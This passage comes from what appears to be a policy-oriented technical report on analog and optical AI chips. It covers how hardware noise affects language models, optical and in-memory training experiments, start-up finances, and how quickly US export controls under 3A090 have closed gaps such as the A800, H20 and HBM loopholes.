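Noise also affected safety behaviour. Unadapted Phi-3-mini refused 82 percent of harmful requests on a standard test without noise and about 73 percent with it, though the result with noise varied widely between runs. The adapted version refused about 81 percent under noise. A model that passes a safety test on a GPU may therefore need another test on the analog machine.

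Retraining may not be necessary. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, rearrange the numbers before they reach the array. Part of their method multiplies the weights W by a matrix R that mixes the outputs, and a digital circuit reverses the mixing afterwards:

W·x = Rᵀ · [(R·W) · x]

The answer is the same because RᵀR = 1. But if four outputs would have been 8, 0, 0 and 0, the mixed ones each have a magnitude of 4. The converter then needs only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. In simulations of resistive memory with 6-bit converters, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, scored 27.0 without the method, 72.2 with it and 74.4 on exact hardware. The extra digital work was less than 1 percent of all operations.

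| Model | Weights (billions) | Test | Without analog errors | With simulated errors, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | Nine benchmarks | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | Nine benchmarks | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | Sentence completion | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | Four benchmarks | 74.4 | 72.2 |

The third row comes from *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), which trains a small set of additional weights and does not model how the cells drift over time. The tests and noise models differ between rows, but Karfakis and Gupta also found smaller losses in larger models under the same conditions. This is encouraging for frontier models, although nobody has shown that the trend continues to a trillion weights.

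Demonstrations on real chips are much smaller. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues, 2025) describes running a language model with 7.1 million distinct weights on phase-change hardware. Its average accuracy over seven tasks was 1.8 percent below the exact version. As the cells' conductance drifted, accuracy fell by about 5 percent more over 30 days, and recalibration cut that additional loss to under 1 percent.

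### The capacity problem

ALBERT's 7.1 million weights filled 28.3 million memory devices, four per weight, because spreading a weight over several devices reduces its error. An earlier IBM project needed five chips and more than 140 million devices for a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023, *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*).

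That speech chip is also the clearest real example of hardware that 3A090 might not cover on either reading. It had no digital computing cores, and the team did some of the remaining work off the chip. But Ambrogio and colleagues wrote that a marketable product would need such cores, so the example probably won't apply to commercial chips.

Storing all of a large model's weights on today's analog chips takes a very large number of them. Phi-3-mini would fill about 900 of IBM's 64-core chips. A model with a trillion weights would need about 240,000 of the IBM chips or 12,500 of Mythic's first-generation chips, while four Nvidia Rubin GPUs have enough memory to hold the same weights at 8 bits.

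The alternative is to load the model in parts, but writing flash cells precisely is slow because a controller must apply a pulse, measure the result and repeat until the value is close enough. If each cell took ten microseconds and a chip wrote a thousand at once, writing 80 million weights would take 0.8 seconds. A single chip would then need almost three hours for one pass through a trillion-weight model, and each pass adds only one word fragment to each user's text.

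Wear would be the first limit on running the trillion-weight model by rewriting the chip. Microchip's *Mythic selects memBrain technology from Silicon Storage Technology* describes the cell for Mythic's next generation, which stores up to 8 bits and lasts for 100,000 write cycles. One pass through the model would use 12,500 of those cycles, so the chip would wear out after eight passes. Wear hardly matters if the weights stay in place, since installing a new model every month for ten years would use only 120 cycles. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, reduce writing further by leaving the original weights fixed and accumulating small changes to a separate set before programming them. EnCharge's SRAM does not wear out in this way and rewrites quickly, so its limit is the supply of weights from outside the chip.

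IBM proposes to solve this by stacking memory cells in many layers, as makers of flash storage already do. In *Efficient scaling of large language models with mixture of experts*, Büchel and colleagues examine this approach for models that use only a few of their parts, or experts, for each word. Such models have many weights but need little computation per word, which suits dense memory with modest speed. The researchers cite up to a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs for this combination. That figure is an estimate for a future machine, but stacking is the most plausible route from analog memory to compute that matters for frontier AI, at least for running models.

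The TPP formula would be a poor measure of such a machine because it counts every array as running at peak speed at the same time. A language model runs its layers in sequence, so a single user's request leaves most arrays idle. The 12,500 Mythic chips would have a combined TPP of 2.5 million, about the same as 18 Rubins, even if only a small fraction of them were working at any moment.

### Peking University's equation solver

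The analog chip with the most dramatic headlines finds the unknown list x in the equation A·x = b. It does not run language models. Zuo, Wang and colleagues built it and described it in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (*Nature Electronics*, October 2025).

The method gets exact answers from inexact hardware by repeatedly correcting an approximate answer. Suppose someone has to solve 7.3 × x = 10 but can divide only by 7. The first answer, 1.429, gives 10.43 when multiplied by 7.3, which is 0.43 too much. Dividing that excess by 7 and subtracting the result from the first answer gives 1.367, which is close to the true value of 1.370. Each further round shrinks the error by a similar factor.

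In the Peking University machine, a small array holds A₀, a crude version of the matrix with only 3 bits per number. Amplifiers connect its outputs back to its inputs, and the circuit settles on an approximate solution in about 120 nanoseconds. A larger chip then multiplies that solution by the full matrix to find the remaining error r, and the cycle repeats:

correction = A₀⁻¹ · r

new r = old r − A · correction

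The second step has to be precise, so the larger chip uses the number-splitting method described earlier, with 3-bit digits. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision. After ten cycles, the team inverted a 16 × 16 matrix with 24-bit precision, comparable to ordinary 32-bit floating point. Even a 4 × 4 problem with 12-bit numbers took 288 low-precision multiplications.

According to a press article on Peking University's website, the device could become 1,000 times faster than top processors such as Nvidia's H100 "with future improvements". The speed curves in the paper are projections that assume arrays of at least 32 × 32 for the approximate step, but the team had built only 8 × 8 arrays. With the measured circuit speeds, the projected advantage on a 128 × 128 matrix is about tenfold. A thousandfold advantage would also require faster amplifiers and arrays large enough to hold the whole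 matrix at once.

The comparison is also with a single core of the H100, which Zuo and colleagues rate at a few billion operations per second. That matches one of the chip's 16,896 basic arithmetic units, so a thousandfold gain over it would equal about 6 percent of a whole H100. At 32 bits, the solver would have a TPP of roughly 130. The projected energy saving of nearly a hundredfold does not depend on the single-core comparison and is the more interesting claim, though it too assumes the improved circuits.

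The chips would probably be used in wireless base stations and scientific computing. In the base-station application, the team matched a digital processor at separating signals from several phones. Running a language model requires multiplying by known weights far more often than solving equations. The chips do show that a commercial 40-nanometre process can produce reliable 3-bit cells, which China could manufacture without the restricted lithography machines.

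### The business record

Mythic's history shows how hard it has been to sell analog memory chips. The company had raised $165.2 million by May 2021, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding* (2021), and planned mass production. In late 2022 it ran out of cash before earning significant revenue. It received $13 million in rescue funding in March 2023 and appointed Taner Ozcelik, formerly of Nvidia, as chief executive in June 2024.

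In December 2025, Mythic (2025) announced another $125 million in funding and claimed a hundredfold energy advantage over the best GPUs. Its rounds since its founding add up to about $303 million, so the "more than $175 million" total in SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) probably leaves out much of the money raised before the collapse. Mythic also plans a small chip bonded beneath a camera sensor, and the pair would use less than 1 watt, according to Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026).

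Mythic also wants to sell to data centres, where it would lose the exemption that protects the EN100. It might not need the exemption, because manufacturers usually build embedded flash with planar transistors, and a chip made entirely with planar transistors has no defined performance density. Even if all its analog units counted, such a chip could probably reach almost 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second before 3A090 clearly applied. That is 24 times the speed of Mythic's first generation.

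EnCharge has avoided a similar crisis so far. It had raised more than $144 million by early 2025, and its first early-access programme for the EN100 was full at launch.

Rain AI, a San Francisco start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, fared worse. In 2019, OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of Rain's chips. Rain began with analog resistive memory but later moved to digital in-memory computing, which would have put its processors clearly within the wording of 3A090. A planned $150 million funding round fell through, and by mid-2025 the company was looking for a buyer.

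The US government had already made a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco sell its stake in Rain, after a national security review of foreign investment that did not rely on any definition of a chip. Aramco's venture arm now holds a stake in Neurophos, and the same kind of review could apply there even if BIS never settles what counts as a digital processing unit.

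## Training neural networks on optical and analog hardware

Most of the chips described so far run models already trained on digital hardware. Researchers have also trained networks on optical and analog hardware, but either the networks were tiny or the optical or analog hardware did little of the arithmetic. In the largest experiment, on a language model with about a billion parameters (adjustable weights), optics performed well under 1 percent of the operations, and training took about ten times as long as on a GPU alone. A chip that only runs models could still help a developer train them, because using it to run existing models would free GPUs for training.

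### What training adds to inference

Training repeats three stages, as *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory* describes. In the forward pass, the network processes an example and the machine compares the answer with the correct one. In the backward pass, the machine sends the error back through the layers to work out each weight's share of it, called the gradient. It then adjusts every weight slightly. For a layer with weights W, inputs a and outputs z = W·a, the last two stages are:

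error passed back = (Wᵀ · δ) × slope of the non-linear step before the layer

new W = old W − η · δ · aᵀ

Here δ is the error at the layer's output, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that limits each change. Training takes three multiplications per weight for each token (word fragment), while inference takes one, so training is usually estimated at 6 operations per parameter per token and inference at 2.

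Optical and analog hardware can do the backward multiplication fairly naturally. Light sent backwards through an interferometer mesh undergoes the transposed transformation. In a resistive memory array, voltages on the columns produce the transposed sums on the rows.

Large training batches also reduce the effect of slow weight loading on a mesh's speed. If the 128-input mesh from the earlier example processed a batch of 4 million tokens at ten billion lists per second, it could use each weight setting for 400 microseconds. If its heaters took 10 microseconds to settle, the mesh would spend about 2 percent of the time waiting for them.

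The weight update suits a mesh less well, because δ and a are both new for each example and there is no fixed matrix to load. The mesh could hold a block of inputs while the errors pass through it. In a layer with 16,384 outputs, 16,384 lists would then pass through at each setting, which takes 1.6 microseconds. Heaters change the settings so slowly that the mesh would sit idle 86 percent of the time. Faster phase shifters, such as those made from lithium niobate, would remove most of this delay.

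During training, the machine must also store the inputs to every layer until the error signal returns to that layer. For 4 million tokens and 100 layers with 16,384 inputs each, this takes 6.6 terabytes at 8 bits per number. Developers can save space by recomputing some of these values, but the rest must be stored in digital memory.

Gradients within one network often differ in size by factors of many thousands. If a machine with eight effective bits scales its signal to fit the largest gradients, those much smaller than 1/256 of the largest are lost in the noise.

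### An update smaller than one step

Suppose a device stores weights between −1 and 1 in 256 levels, so neighbouring levels are about 0.0078 apart. A weight is at 0.498, its gradient calls for an increase, and the learning rate makes that increase 0.0002:

exact new weight = 0.498 + 0.0002 = 0.4982

nearest level the device can store = 0.498

The update is 1/39 of a step, so the device rounds it to zero. After 1,000 such updates the weight should be 0.698, but it is still 0.498.

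One remedy is to add up the small changes in digital memory and write to the device only when they amount to a full step, which in this example takes 40 updates. This also reduces wear. A run on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 20 million has a million updates, ten times the number of writes that the flash cell described earlier can withstand. Writing once every 40 updates would keep the cell within that limit. But the machine must then store each weight's pending change precisely in digital memory.

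Another remedy is stochastic rounding, in which each update has a one in 39 chance of moving the device a full step. The average change is then right, but the result is noisy. After 1,000 updates, the weight would have risen by about 0.2, give or take 0.04.

### Small networks that learn on optical hardware

Engineers usually train photonic networks on a digital computer and then copy the weights to the chip. The review *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* calls training on the hardware itself underexplored. Researchers have tried it mainly to improve accuracy, since no chip exactly matches the computer's model of it.

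Pai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks*, measured gradients with light. *Science* published the work in 2023. The team sent light through an interferometer mesh three times: forwards carrying the data, backwards carrying the error, and forwards carrying a combination of the two. A tap beside each phase shifter diverted 3 percent of the light to an infrared camera. The gradient for that phase shifter came from three brightness readings:

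gradient = (combined − forward − backward) ÷ 2

The network had three layers of 4 × 4 multiplications and learned from 200 points on a plane. One task was to tell whether a point lay inside a circle. With the learned settings, a computer model of the chip classified 96 percent of the test points correctly. On a harder task with two crescents, accuracy was 94 percent, and it rose to about 97 percent when the team replaced the measured phases of the light with the true ones, so measurement error affected what the network learned. In a separate test, the gradients became less accurate as the mesh approached its best settings.

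A computer calculated the non-linear steps and their slopes, and applied the rule for updating weights. This division of labour is promising for large meshes because light does the N² multiplications, leaving the computer with work that grows only with N. Some runs took 31 hours because the camera had to move around the chip, but built-in detectors would remove that delay.

Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), of Nokia Bell Labs, moved more of the training process onto the chip in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*. Their network had two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, with 24 weights in total. It trained on 50 points and correctly classified up to 92.5 percent of a 200-point set. A microcontroller still stored the data, applied the final non-linear step and calculated the overall error. When the team trained the same network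 on a computer and copied the weights to the chip, accuracy varied widely between trials because of manufacturing differences. When they trained it on the chip, it was as accurate as an ideal digital network. This is good evidence that on-chip training can compensate for a photonic chip's flaws, but it provides little information about speed.

*Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger optical network from Tsinghua University. Its optical path is symmetrical from end to end, so the researchers could send the error forwards along the same path as the data. Their deepest network had eight layers of 160,000 adjustable pixels each, or about 1.3 million parameters. It sorted small pictures of clothing into ten classes with 92.5 percent accuracy. Weights trained on a computer reached 96.0 percent in an ideal simulation but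 only 58.8 percent on the same optical hardware. A four-layer network scored 59.5 percent on photographs from four ImageNet categories, where guessing would score 25 percent.

Electronics loaded the data and calculated the non-linear steps and gradients. The modulators changed at most 60 times per second, so sending 30,000 images through eight layers one at a time would take more than an hour. Xue and colleagues expect faster modulators to make the method quicker than training on GPUs, but they have not shown this.

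The 2026 examples are also small. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bio-inspired backpropagation-free training for optical neural networks*, give each layer its own target instead of sending gradients back, and report 94 percent accuracy on four classes of handwritten digits. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) describes a chip with 1,796 parameters that has not yet been made but reaches 94.49 percent accuracy on all ten digits in simulation. After ordinary training on a computer, the team fine-tunes the network by nudging all the weights at once at random and checking whether the error falls. Each step needs the same number of passes through the hardware regardless of how many weights there are, whereas nudging them one at a time would need 3,592 passes.

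The team concludes that this method will scale very well. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues are less optimistic in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), a review that *Nature* published in 2025. They estimate that the method's total training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Each nudge takes little time but reveals very little about any single weight, so a larger network needs more nudges.

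### A billion parameters and a random matrix

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters, which they call by far a record for unconventional hardware. They used direct feedback alignment, a method that replaces the transposed weights in the backward pass with a fixed random matrix T:

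error signal for a layer = T · error at the network's output

This works because the ordinary weights gradually adapt until the random signals push them in a useful direction. A random matrix is also easy to build in optics, because nobody needs to know its values or load them. An array of tiny mirrors imprints the error on a laser beam, a cloudy material scatters the light, and a camera records the pattern.

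The optical processor can handle a million inputs and two million outputs. It runs at the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts, which is close to an H100's 8-bit speed. But the inputs can only be −1, 0 or 1 and the user can't choose the matrix, so the device cannot run a model. 3A090 would not apply to it at any speed, because it is a rack-mounted box rather than an integrated circuit.

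In the language experiment, a GPU still did the forward pass, the backward pass within each block of layers and the weight updates. The optical step turned about a thousand numbers into another thousand, a calculation of roughly 2 million operations. Ordinary training of a model this size takes about 6.4 billion operations per token. The run went through 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue twice and took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary training. The model saw only 24 tokens at a time, and its text lacked logical connections between lines.

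Wang and colleagues had better results on problems with very large inputs and outputs. A model with 134 million parameters learned to predict global temperatures about as well as a conventionally trained one. In a speed test on synthetic data, a network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons took 13.09 milliseconds per example with the optics and 13.39 without. The optical method remained faster in networks of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

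Passing the error back accounts for a third of the operations in training, so even if optics did all of it instantly, training would be at most 1.5 times as fast. Direct feedback alignment also tends to produce a worse model than ordinary training for the same amount of computation, which could cancel the speedup.

### Memory arrays that update their own weights

Analog memory can avoid much of the data movement in training by updating the weights where they are stored. Pulses on the rows and columns of an array adjust all its cells at once. But real cells often respond unequally to upward and downward pulses. Suppose an upward pulse adds 0.01 × (1 − w) to a weight w and a downward pulse subtracts 0.01 × (1 + w). At w = 0.5, an upward pulse adds 0.005 and a downward pulse subtracts 0.015. After 100 pairs of pulses that should cancel out, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06. Gradients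 fluctuate constantly during training, so this effect can erase what the network has learned.

IBM's Tiki-Taka algorithm uses two arrays to deal with this. One collects the gradients, with zero set at the point where upward and downward pulses balance. The algorithm regularly transfers the result to the other array, which holds the weights. In *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024), Tiki-Taka came within 1 percentage point of digital training on handwritten digits, while plain analog updates lost more than 6 points with one type of network. On a harder image task, where only the network's last layer was analog, both analog methods did slightly better than digital training, perhaps because noise made the network more robust.

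The zero point has to be accurate, and setting it for every cell is difficult. Rasch, Carta and colleagues, most of them at IBM, developed two algorithms that don't need a precise zero point (*Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, 2024). An alternative is to accumulate gradients digitally, as in the earlier example, but the researchers note that this limits the speed-up. Another team has since run one of the algorithms, AGAD, on a real array of resistive cells (*Implementation of offset corrected AGAD algorithm on 130-nm CMOS technology–based RRAM array*).

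Cells with few conductance levels are another obstacle. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) proposes using several arrays, each trained to correct the error left by the ones before it. If each cell had 16 levels, adding a second array scaled down by a factor of 16 would give 256 combinations but require twice as many cells. The results so far are for image classification. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, still describes making analog training work across different kinds of model as an open problem. It describes a hybrid as promising, with analog arrays doing the large multiplications and digital logic handling the sensitive sums and weight updates.

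### The distance to a frontier run

| Experiment | Trained parameters | Task and result | Work left to digital electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford mesh, 2022 | A few dozen | Points in a circle, 96% | Non-linear steps, weight updates |
| Nokia chip, 2025 | 24 | Points in squares, 92.5% | Data storage, last non-linear step, overall error |
| Tsinghua optical bench, 2024 | 1.3 million | Pictures of clothing, 92.5% | Data loading, non-linear steps, gradients |
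| Random-matrix processor, 2024 | 1.07 billion | Film dialogue, poor text | Over 99% of operations |

A trillion-parameter model has about 900 times as many parameters as the model in the random-matrix experiment and almost 800,000 times as many as the Tsinghua network, whose parameters were themselves optical.

The gap in operations is far wider. The film-dialogue run took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations if the machine processed each token once per pass, or up to 3.7 × 10¹⁷ if it processed 24 overlapping windows. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, more than a billion times as many. One Nvidia Rubin at its peak 8-bit speed could complete the film-dialogue run in about 20 seconds.

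Momeni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no method for training physical networks had matched the scale and performance of digital backpropagation, and the later experiments described here don't change that. They wrote that an ideal method would need no mathematical model of the hardware, save time and energy, and tolerate drift and differences between devices. They found no method that fully achieved any of these three properties.

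### Digital training at 8 and 4 bits

The low precision of analog hardware looks like less of a problem than it once did. In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model largely with 8-bit multiplications. In 2025, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly with 4-bit multiplications and got nearly the same accuracy as with 8 bits. If 4 bits are enough for a GPU, an optical chip with 4 or 5 effective bits might seem precise enough too.

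But low-precision training depends on scale factors as well as short numbers. In Nvidia's format, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. The 4-bit numbers have a maximum magnitude of 6 and a smallest nonzero magnitude of 0.5. If the largest gradient in a block is 0.006, a scale of 0.001 lets the block represent magnitudes from 0.0005 to 0.006. Another block with gradients a thousand times smaller has its own scale, so those gradients aren't rounded to zero.

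An analog array adds up all its products before a converter reads the result, so it can't easily apply a different scale to each block of inputs. With blocks of 16, an array with 128 inputs would have to read out eight partial sums for each output, which takes eight conversions instead of one. The extra conversions would cancel much of the energy savings of large arrays. Larger blocks need fewer conversions but lose more of the small values.

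Training also depends on GPUs adding up products with extra precision. An exact sum of 16 products in Nvidia's 4-bit format can take 13 bits, and a sum of 128 can take 16. DeepSeek found that its GPUs kept only about 14 bits during 8-bit calculations, which was too few for long sums. It therefore moved the partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. An 8-bit converter is 64 times coarser than a 14-bit one.

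Random errors do less damage than this comparison suggests because they partly average out over a large batch, but errors that are always in the same direction, such as those from a badly calibrated coupler, do not average out.

Training also requires a precise digital copy of the weights, for the reason given in the step-size example. A common training method keeps three 32-bit numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages of its gradients. For a trillion weights, that is 12 terabytes, about as much memory as 42 Rubins have. An optical training machine would therefore still need a lot of digital memory, probably including HBM for the data it uses most often.

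### Precise results from imprecise optics

*Mirage* (2023), a design for a photonic training chip, gets around the precision limit with residue numbers. It replaces each number by its remainders after division by several small numbers, and calculates with the remainders separately. With the divisors 31, 32 and 33, the multiplication 100 × 200 works like this:

| | Divided by 31 | Divided by 32 | Divided by 33 |
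|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 100 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Remainder of 200 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Remainder of their product | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The only whole number from 0 to 32,735 that leaves remainders of 5, 0 and 2 when divided by 31, 32 and 33 is 20,000. The optics need to distinguish only 33 levels, a little over five bits, but the combined result is exact to about 15 bits. Light is well suited to this because its phase returns to zero after each full cycle, just as a remainder returns to zero at each multiple of the divisor.

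The designers report accuracy comparable to 32-bit digital training. They estimate that, using the same energy, the chip would train more than 23.8 times as fast as a digital systolic array like those in Google's TPUs. These results are for a proposed design, and a working chip would also have to supply its optics with data at that speed.

Noise is a more basic concern, because a small error in a remainder becomes a large error in the answer. If a detector reads the first remainder as 6 instead of 5, the result changes from 20,000 to 4,160. If the typical random error is a tenth of the distance between levels, which is quite good for analog hardware, about one reading in 1.7 million would still land on the wrong level. With 128 detectors each taking ten billion readings per second, this would produce more than 700,000 wrong results per second. A designer can add further divisors to detect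 such errors, or use more light to make them rarer, but both reduce the energy saving. Even without these measures, each multiplication takes three optical channels instead of one.

Residue numbers remain the most direct solution to the precision problem because they let optical hardware do exact arithmetic without changing the training method. They do not reduce the need for digital memory.

### Inference-only chips and the GPUs they free

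Momeni and colleagues consider running large models the most accessible opportunity for physical neural networks. They cite a projection that optics could run current models about 100 times as efficiently as the best digital electronics of 2023. But they also write that a commercial machine would have to be thousands or even millions of times more efficient than digital hardware to displace it, so the projected gain would be too small by their standard.

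OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year to serve users. If optical or analog chips had taken over a tenth of that serving, they would have freed 85,000 H100-equivalents for training, slightly more than the compute at Huawei's whole Horinger site. Matching that amount in total processing performance would take about 1.3 million of Lightmatter's current packages. If optical or analog chips had taken over all of the serving, the compute available for training would have doubled. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a doubling equals about five months of growth.

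Reinforcement learning could make the effect larger, because the model generates many attempts and then trains on them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. But memory access often slows GPUs when they generate text. If they ran at 5 percent of their peak speed while generating and 40 percent while training, generation would take 73 percent of the time. If other hardware handled generation, the same GPUs could train the model on 3.7 times as many attempts in the same time.

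A photonic processor fed from ordinary HBM would also have to wait for data, so it would not help much. Analog chips that store the weights in place look more suitable, although the weights must be rewritten at every training update. If 12,500 flash chips held a trillion-weight model and rewrote their cells in parallel, each update would take 0.8 seconds at the writing speed assumed earlier. Ten thousand updates would use a tenth of the cells' 100,000 write cycles, so neither writing speed nor endurance rules out training on these chips.

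Noise could still disrupt the learning. The training method assumes that the attempts came from the same model that the GPUs are updating, but analog errors change the probability of each token. If each probability were off by 1 percent in a random direction, the probability of a 1,000-token answer would typically be off by about a third. If all the errors were in the same direction, it would be off by a factor of about 20,000. Developers can correct for moderate differences by recalculating the probabilities on GPUs, but this uses up some of the time saved.

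The models would also have to be much larger than any that researchers have tested on analog memory. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reviews earlier studies of language models on this hardware and finds that the models had 1 to 3 billion parameters. The simulated model described earlier is larger, at 14 billion parameters, but still far short of a trillion.

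A company that can buy as many GPUs as it wants gains little from an inference-only chip unless the chip is cheaper to run. A developer whose GPU supply is limited by export controls would gain more, since moving inference to other chips leaves more GPUs for training. Chinese developers can already move inference to Huawei's digital chips, so an analog chip would have to be cheaper or easier to make in volume to add much.

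## How fast the US has extended its chip rules, and through which components

BIS has taken between seven months and four years to close a gap in its AI chip controls, although it can put a drafted rule into force within days. Optical processors have so far taken even longer to go from a first demonstration to volume sales. BIS would therefore probably have time to add them to 3A090 if it started work when customers received working samples. It can already restrict many of these machines through their memory, digital chips or packaging.

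### Chips designed around the thresholds

In November 2022, a month after BIS issued the first version of 3A090, Nvidia released the A800 for China. It kept the A100's full processing speed, with a TPP of 4,992, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, below 3A090's threshold of 600. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, which would equal about 31,500 H100s.

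The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link condition. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's most powerful data-centre chips. By then the A800 had been on the market for about eleven months and the H800 for about seven.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 thresholds. It had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the second tier begins for most chips, and its density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the rules cover slower chips. Its memory was faster than an H100's, at about 4 terabytes per second, which made it good at generating text. On 9 April 2025, about 14 months after sales began, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its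 memory or link bandwidth. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and the first ones followed in August.

Nvidia had to reduce link speed in the first case and processing speed in the second. The maker of an analog-only accelerator would not have to reduce either, because 3A090 does not measure analog arithmetic. But the H20 letter shows that BIS can restrict a chip for its memory bandwidth, which is measured the same way for analog and digital processors.

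### Memory and foundries

The US next extended its rules to HBM through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024. Exporters had to comply with the HBM part by the end of that month. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The control covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, delivers nearly 7 (about 819 gigabytes per second from about 120 square millimetres), while ordinary server memory delivers far less than 1.

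The HBM control applies regardless of what kind of processor the memory is for, so a Chinese photonics company cannot buy HBM stacks from abroad without a licence. But the control has a large exception for HBM that shares a package with a logic chip, if the package's main function is processing. If a foreign company sold a finished photonic processor with HBM inside, the HBM control would probably not apply, and any restriction would again depend on whether 3A090 covered the processor.

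In January 2025 BIS focused on foundries, presuming that 3A090 covers logic chips made at 16 nanometres or below. BIS (2025) explained that customers could misstate a chip's speed and that contracts could prevent a foundry from examining the design. A packaging company could also later combine several modest chips into a powerful one. BIS had also learned that chips could reach the 3A090 threshold with fewer than the 50 billion transistors it had used as a warning sign in 2023. It therefore chose properties that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packager.

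A foundry could overcome the presumption if an approved or authorised designer vouched for the chip, or if either the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Small designers without approved status mostly relied on the transistor count, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade press report. In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor-count routes to designers based in, or owned from, China, Russia and other listed countries, and did the same for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

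TSMC reacted by going further than the rule. It halted affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips for these customers, but only if the chips use no HBM and need no advanced packaging. A test based on the manufacturing process also affects many chips unrelated to AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists processors for phones, televisions and cars among those at risk.

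| Gap | Opened | Closed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months |
| A800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025, partly reopened that summer | About 14 months |
| Transistor-count routes for Chinese designers | January 2025 | November 2026 | 22 months |
| HBM sold separately | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 months |
| Remote use of controlled chips | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |
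| Analog-only chips | November 2023 | Still open | Over 36 months so far |

The gap for remote use took longest to close, even though BIS had known about it from the start. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces it to a January 2009 BIS opinion that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS repeated that view in 2014. The analog gap has lasted longer than the HBM gap did, but so far no company has sold a chip fast enough to exploit it.

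### Rules that bind before comment, and letters

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they can enforce it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from that requirement, as BIS notes in its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). BIS usually issues an interim final rule, which binds exporters immediately but can be amended after BIS reads their comments. It filed the November 2026 rule on the 16th and put it into force on the 19th. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to Morrison Foerster.

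When companies asked for more notice in 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That is a good reason to act quickly, but errors can then stay in force for a long time. BIS deleted the analog clause in an interim final rule, so photonics companies could not object beforehand. They could comment until 18 December 2023, but a year later, in the HBM rule, BIS wrote that it was still reviewing the comments.

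BIS can act faster by letter than by rule. The regulations let it inform a single company that it needs a licence, even orally, as long as written notice follows within two working days. The AI chip controls began with a letter to Nvidia in August 2022, six weeks before the first rule. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC by letter to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, after analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. BIS introduced the foundry presumption two months later.

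A letter to Neurophos could therefore stop exports of its processor from the United States within days, before BIS had settled the meaning of "digital processing unit". But it would bind only Neurophos, and competitors might not hear of it. Nvidia disclosed its letters because it has to tell shareholders about large losses, a duty most start-ups do not have. A letter also covers only goods already subject to US export rules, and an analog chip made in Taiwan may not be.

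### How long the hardware takes

An experienced company with a digital design needs about a year to go from first working silicon to volume production. Manufacturing alone takes three or four months on an advanced process, and testing often finds errors that require a second manufacturing run. Optical processors have taken much longer. Lightmatter presented its accelerator in 2020, published results from a working processor in 2025 and expects no photonic computing product before 2030. Lightelligence had not brought its optical computers to mass production five years after its first.

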